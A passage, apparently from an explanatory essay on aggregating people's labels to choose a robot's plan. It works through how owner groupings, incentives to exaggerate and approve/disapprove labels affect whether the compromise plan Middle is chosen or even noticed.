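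Under this rule, how the company groups owners can also determine what the robot picks. Suppose nine owners are like Ana and one is like Ben. If Ben is his own group, the robot picks Middle, which takes 0.4 from each of the nine and gives Ben 0.3. If the company puts him in Ana's group, the robot picks Fast.

Sharing also brings back the incentive to exaggerate, which Ben did not have while honest labels were enough to get his group Careful.

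PREC's labels might not even reveal the compromise. Suppose people call a plan good only when it is worth more than 0.5 to them, as the scripted users did. Ana then approves only of Fast and Ben only of Careful. Both label Middle bad, so their labels don't show that each prefers it to the other's favourite. To learn this, the company would have to ask people to compare the plans they had rejected.
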